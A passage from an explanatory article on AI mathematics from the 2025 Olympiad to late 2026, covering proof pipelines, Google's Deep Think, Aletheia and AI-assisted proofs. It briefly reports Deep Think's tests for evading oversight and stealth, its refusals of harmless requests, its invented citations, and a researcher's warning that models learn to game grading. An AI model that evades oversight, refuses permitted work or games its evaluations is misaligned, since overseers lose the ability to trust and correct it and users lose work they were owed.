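The table weakens his argument here, because no public model averaged more than 0.3 points on Problem 2. A rating of 5 or 20 measures difficulty for students, and full marks on Problems 1 and 2 were a bigger advance for language models than those ratings suggest.

### The same model with a better procedure

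Burnham's best support came from Huang and Yang (2025), two academics who had no access to Google's special model. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, they solved the same five problems using the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training.

In their procedure, the model first drafts a proof, almost always using its full limit of 32,768 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. A second call gives it a fresh allowance to improve the draft. The same model, instructed to act as a strict grader, then lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. The model revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. The procedure accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times.

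Repeated checking can make up for a poor checker. In the worst case of the earlier hypothetical example, 5% of attempts succeed and the checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones, so only 14% of accepted proofs are correct after one check. If a proof must pass five independent checks, 59% of correct proofs are accepted but only 0.24% of wrong ones, and the share of accepted proofs that are correct rises to 93%. Checks by the same model will make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

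The prompts in the first version of the paper suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. Of the five problems Gemini 2.5 Pro now solved, these were the two on which it had previously done worst. Davis and Marcus thought the hints made the result less clear-cut. Traders on Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* also objected to the hints, and noted that the paper mentioned no time limit. The objection to the hints was fair, because choosing a method is a large part of solving an olympiad problem.

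Huang and Yang responded in a later version by deleting the hints and solving both problems again, which used more computation. By October 2025 they had also solved the first five problems with Grok 4 and GPT-5, but none of the three models had solved Problem 6. Gemini's answer was 4,048, and its attempted proof that this was optimal assumed that every tile lies wholly to the left or wholly to the right of the empty squares. The central tile of the 4 by 4 pinwheel is a counterexample, because it lies to the left of the empty square in one row and to the right of the empty square in the next.

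The authors ran the procedure "some number of times" without giving the number, so their comparison with the best-of-32 scores does not control for computing effort. In August, Epoch AI noted that nobody had independently verified the result. Better evidence comes from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. The MathArena team ran the published code on that exam, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the procedure, enough for third place among 434 human participants.

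### Reliability on work that is hard to check

Burnham did consider the reliability of the five proofs a real accomplishment. Gold required solving all five problems, with one submission for each. A system with an independent 80% chance on each problem would solve all five only a third of the time, and one with a 95% chance would do so 77% of the time. A single exam cannot measure such rates precisely, but two companies' systems passed it in the same week.

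Wei thought this mattered far more than Burnham did. In his announcement, which *openai claims imo gold medal* reproduces, he compared benchmarks by how long their problems take the best humans, which had risen from about a minute for MATH to ten minutes for the AIME, an American qualifying exam with numerical answers, and about 100 minutes for the IMO. He also stressed how hard such long proofs are to check. If training can make a model reliable there, it may do the same in other fields where experts recognise good work but have no answer key to check it against. Burnham agreed that this was relevant far beyond mathematics. Davis and Marcus were more cautious, and saw little reason to assume the methods would work in other fields when neither company had explained why its system worked so well.

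The kind of system that succeeded was also a surprise. Burnham had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, but saw only a 60% chance that any language model would solve at least three problems. A language model then solved five in ordinary prose, without formal tools.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the IMO version with different earlier models. It was a moderate step up from the models of spring 2025, and Huang and Yang showed that a good procedure could produce most of that improvement. The forecasters of 2021 and 2022 started from systems that struggled with school mathematics. They would still have been surprised, only a few months earlier, because Gemini 2.5 Pro already had most of the ability.

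### From contests to research

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Kevin Buzzard rejected the idea that a machine able to solve IMO problems would be useful to research mathematicians. In the thread that Jiang had started, he wrote that he had arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal and had been in no position to help research mathematicians. He called it a "big open question" whether AI would progress from high-school techniques to problems that demand a deep understanding of modern research, and he had no opinion on the answer.

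Jiang partly disagreed, saying that a mathematician with a gold medallist always on call, and no qualms about wasting the medallist's time, could hand over toy examples and small points of confusion. A commenter on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* had earlier gone further, arguing that in some areas research problems are easier than the harder IMO problems for anyone who knows enough earlier results and can combine them. That would favour language models, which are trained on far more text than any person has read. But research, unlike the IMO, has no coordinators to read every submission. Another participant in Jiang's thread said he would not spend more than about ten minutes on a machine's prose proof, even of something he really cared about.

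Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He did not think AI was clearly close to proving the Riemann hypothesis, and he listed obstacles including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He added that some or all of these might be solved soon, or might have been solved already.

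## What happened after the medal, August 2025 to December 2026

By December 2026, two results had answered Buzzard's question about research. An Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and a team of Google's AI agents had proved one case of a 42-year-old conjecture in number theory. Deep Think had no known part in the first proof and at most an indirect part in the second. The first development in Deep Think's own history after the Olympiad was a weaker model.

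### The version subscribers got

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers on 1 August 2025. The gold-level IMO version had needed hours to work on its problems. The public version was much faster and tuned for everyday use, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, and only a select group of mathematicians and researchers could use the IMO version.

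The public version was faster but scored lower. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that it scored 60.7% on the 2025 IMO, or about 25.5 points, between the bronze cutoff of 19 and the silver cutoff of 28. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about half as much, with each answer selected from 32 proofs. Deep Think had only one attempt at each problem, though it used parallel thinking.

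The card describes the model's training in almost the same words Luong and Lockhart used for the IMO version. If both models were trained the same way, training cannot explain a gap of nearly ten points. Thinking time is the most likely cause, though Google has not confirmed this. The hints given to the IMO version may also have contributed.

### What the safety tests found

Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Tests with a lower alert threshold are meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. Google ran the full set of tests on Deep Think because it differed so much from earlier Gemini 2.5 models.

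The most serious finding concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the critical level if it can give a poorly resourced actor significant help, enough to substantially increase the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chances. They judged that it helped substantially more than web searches with some stages. Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and that further study was needed to determine whether it had reached the critical level. The Decoder overstated the finding when it wrote that the model had crossed a "critical threshold".

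Google released the model anyway, with filters on dangerous answers, automated monitoring backed by human reviewers, and the power to disable abusive accounts. It argued in an internal safety case that these measures dealt with the risks it had identified. Outsiders cannot easily assess that argument because Google withheld the attack scenarios to prevent misuse and its own council reviewed the case. External testers, who had delivered only interim results by then, found the model's answers sometimes specific and actionable, but with errors that only an expert would notice.

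Deep Think also stayed above the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the first to reach. It solved all 13 of Google's medium-difficulty hacking challenges but 3 of the 13 hard ones, with ten attempts at each. On tests of whether a model could evade oversight, it passed 3 of 11 challenges on understanding its own situation and 1 of 4 on stealth. Google put it below the critical level in both areas. In everyday use, the most common safety problem was that the model sometimes refused harmless requests.

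### Epoch AI's evaluation

Google commissioned Epoch AI to assess the public model's mathematics, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports record scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own benchmark of 350 problems with short answers. Deep Think solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from advanced undergraduate work to early research, and 10% of the harder problems in Tier 4. It solved five Tier 4 problems, including one that no other developer's model had solved.

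Epoch AI attributed the gains mainly to better knowledge of the literature and more accurate computation. For example, one problem about a sorting procedure requires a formula from a 2020 paper. Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula but credited the wrong paper. On other attempts it computed the first few cases and guessed the pattern, which gave the right answer without a proof.

Two mathematicians also tried the model on their own work. Paata Ivanisvili gave it eight research problems, and in six cases it cited work that did not exist or did not contain the result. He found GPT-5 Pro much more reliable on references. Dan Romik asked it to find mistakes in his graduate textbook. Many of its reports were false, but it found a real logical error in the commentary on a proof. It also wrote him a useful survey of a famous open problem, with accurate citations but no original ideas.

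The most revealing test used two problems from the 2024 IMO, both rated between 25 and 50 for difficulty, a range missing from the 2025 exam. Deep Think tried each problem ten times and never solved either. Both problems were public before its training data ended, so a success would have meant little, but the repeated failures are more informative.

In the first, a snail called Turbo must cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Meeting a monster sends Turbo back to the start, but he remembers where it was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. The answer is 3, whereas walking straight down each column in turn could take up to 2,023.

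Turbo spends his first attempt walking along the second row until he meets its monster. The rest of that monster's column must be safe, so he only has to get into the column below it. He can step down on the left of the monster and then move sideways, or do the same on the right. The third row has just one monster, so it can block only one of these routes, and the other works. (If the first monster is at the edge of the grid, he needs a staircase-shaped path instead.)

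Deep Think answered 3 in four of its ten runs. In each of those four, it sent Turbo down two neighbouring columns and then argued that some third attempt must succeed, without describing one. Four other runs gave 2,022. A program that checked only the final answer would have marked 40% of the runs correct, but an IMO coordinator would not have found a proof in any of them.

AlphaProof had solved the second problem in 2024, when only five contestants did. Deep Think usually gave the wrong constant and sometimes invented citations in place of missing steps. A Google representative has said that AlphaProof generated training data for Deep Think, so Google's formal and prose systems were less separate than they looked. But that training data did not give the public model AlphaProof's strength on this problem.

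Epoch AI noticed that while most models turn a geometry problem into coordinates and work through the equations, Deep Think more often looked for a geometric fact that shortened the work. The gold-level systems had differed in the same way on Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, where OpenAI's proof used coordinates throughout and Google's used circles through sets of four points.

### From 66% to 92% on harder proofs

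IMO-ProofBench is part of the benchmark that Luong and colleagues published in November 2025. It has 60 proof problems, split evenly between a basic set and an advanced set. The advanced set consists of 18 new problems, the USAMO problems, and altered versions of the 2024 IMO problems.

| System | Advanced set |
|---|---|
| IMO version, July 2025 | about 66% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | about 77% |
| Aletheia | about 92% |

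The share of marks lost fell from about 34% to 8%. Google's researchers built both the test and the top-scoring systems. Aletheia is an agent that can use far more computation on a problem than the model available to subscribers, so the improvement reflects both better models and more computation per problem.

Google also changed how it reported IMO results. For Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) describes an average over four runs at the 2025 problems, with independent experts comparing the answers to reference solutions. An average is a better measure of reliability than one successful run, but the problems had been public for months by then.

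In September 2025 an advanced version of Deep Think solved 10 of 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, another gold-level result. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a publicly downloadable model that reached the gold standard on the 2025 IMO problems. DeepSeek also disclosed training details that Google had left out. It trained one model to grade proofs, then used those grades as the reward for training another model to write proofs.

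### Aletheia and the return of the checker

Aletheia is Google's research agent built on Deep Think. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier checks it for flaws, and a reviser repairs what it can before returning the proof to the verifier. All three work in ordinary language. The agent can search the web, which reduces invented references, and it can report that it has failed. The researchers found that separating the verifier from the generator helped the model detect errors it had missed while writing.

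The loop resembles Huang and Yang's, but the team aimed it at research. Aletheia produced a paper on certain constants in arithmetic geometry, called eigenweights, without human help on the mathematics. The team also ran it on 700 problems that were listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It returned 212 candidate solutions, of which people could clearly grade 200:

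- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but answered an easier reading of the question than Erdős had intended.
- 13 answered the intended question, in several cases with a solution that was already in the literature.

The system scored about 92% on olympiad proofs, but only 6.5% of its graded answers to Erdős's problems were useful. The verifier had passed all the graded answers. When correct proofs are rare, most of the proofs that even a fairly good checker passes are wrong, as in the invented example with a 5% success rate. The 50 misread questions are a separate problem, because a verifier that checks only the logic will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Unlike with olympiad problems, nobody knows beforehand whether one of Erdős's problems has a short solution. Several did, and Aletheia found some of those solutions, but specialists had to sort through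 the rest of its answers.

### Full marks in Shanghai

At the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), both scored 42 out of 42 on solutions submitted to the organisers. Seven of the 666 students also scored 42. In a separate test by the investor Deedy Das, several models already available to the public reached 42, some for between $20 and $51.

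A year earlier, the best model on sale had scored about 13. The two exams were different, so comparing the scores gives a rough measure of progress at best. The price is easier to interpret, because it shows that a perfect score no longer required a specially trained model or a large laboratory's computers. Several systems had the maximum score, so the exam could no longer rank them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

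In July 2025, Daniel Litt chose the Riemann hypothesis as his example of something AI was not clearly close to proving. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It also covers a well-known generalisation of the hypothesis.

He published it in Lean, in about 17 million lines of code. A prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement issued the next day, certifies the proof as correct on four grounds. The formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that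 statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Buzzard had set out these four tests on his blog eight days before the release.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own check and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

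This settles the objection from Jiang's thread that nobody would spend long on a machine's prose proof, since nobody had to read this one before trusting it. But the proof is still hard to understand. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, and still reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. He wrote the guide with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini. In his account, this is the only role a Google model played, and it came after the proof.

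The result is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone. Alpöge had prepared for this problem since his student days. He chose the approach, an analogy with an older proof in a simpler setting, and says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the journalist Konstantin Kakaes's comparison of these months of expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. A person supplied at least some of the long-term planning, which was one of the obstacles on Litt's list.

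OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

### Google's agents and the number 5

Google's result of early December came about in nearly the reverse way. The agents found the proof, and the mathematician learned from it. The result concerns number systems in which factorisation is not unique. If √−5 is allowed alongside the whole numbers, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and neither product breaks down further. The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted its statistics. For "imaginary quadratic" number systems,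 which come from square roots of negative numbers, they predicted that for each odd prime ℓ the group has, on average, exactly two elements that give the identity when ℓ copies are combined.

Mathematicians had known this for ℓ = 3 since 1971, but for ℓ = 5 they could not even show that the average was finite. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a detailed account from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how Cogentic, a multi-agent system running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved the ℓ = 5 case in three stages. It first showed that the average grows at most very slowly, then that it is bounded, and finally that it is exactly 2.

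Elements x with 5x = 0 are hard to count directly because the condition leads to equations of degree five. Cogentic made the problem manageable by introducing a second element, y = 2x. Since 4x = −x, the pair satisfies 2x = y and 2y = −x, and each of these conditions leads only to equations of degree three, as in the case solved in 1971. The remaining count was still difficult, and Cogentic used ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in moving systems, to show that the errors cancel. It then translated the main theorems into Lean, which accepted them.

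Carlo Pagano, the only outside mathematician on the project, understood the central idea only after the proof was complete. He then turned it into a method for any odd prime and gave that back to the agents, which used it to get further results. People still chose the problem, and the team pushed for the exact value after the second stage.

Cogentic's design addresses weaknesses that limited earlier systems. Several provers draft proofs in parallel. One group of reviewers looks for errors in each draft separately, while another compares the drafts to find shared mistakes, which Petrov and colleagues had found to be common when one model makes several attempts. When a draft fails, the system saves any lemma that passes checking and records the failed approach. The agent that assigns the work is not allowed to favour any mathematical approach.

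新智元 does not mention Deep Think. The connection is Aletheia2, the successor to Aletheia, which helped digest the proof and independently improved a bound for ℓ = 7. Thang Luong, who had led the IMO project, also leads the programme behind this work. The work therefore drew on people and an earlier agent from Deep Think, and perhaps on its training methods, but nothing published shows that the mode itself produced any of the proof. Cogentic had already posted six papers on 25 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that people contributed only the initial prompts.

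### Forecasts after the fact

Litt's caution in July 2025 has held up better than his example, because he had allowed that the obstacles might soon be overcome. Romik's view that the public Deep Think lacked the originality and deep reasoning of a good human mathematician was a fair description of that model, but it would have been a poor forecast for the next fifteen months. Burnham's argument that the 2025 exam revealed little still holds, because it was about how much one set of problems could measure. Anyone who concluded from it that progress would be slow would have been badly wrong.

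In 2022, Paul Christiano asked how an IMO gold would change his probability of transformative AI by 2040. In November 2026, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for actually helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. He did not base the warning on the Olympiad. The two statements concern different events, so they do not show how far his views have shifted.
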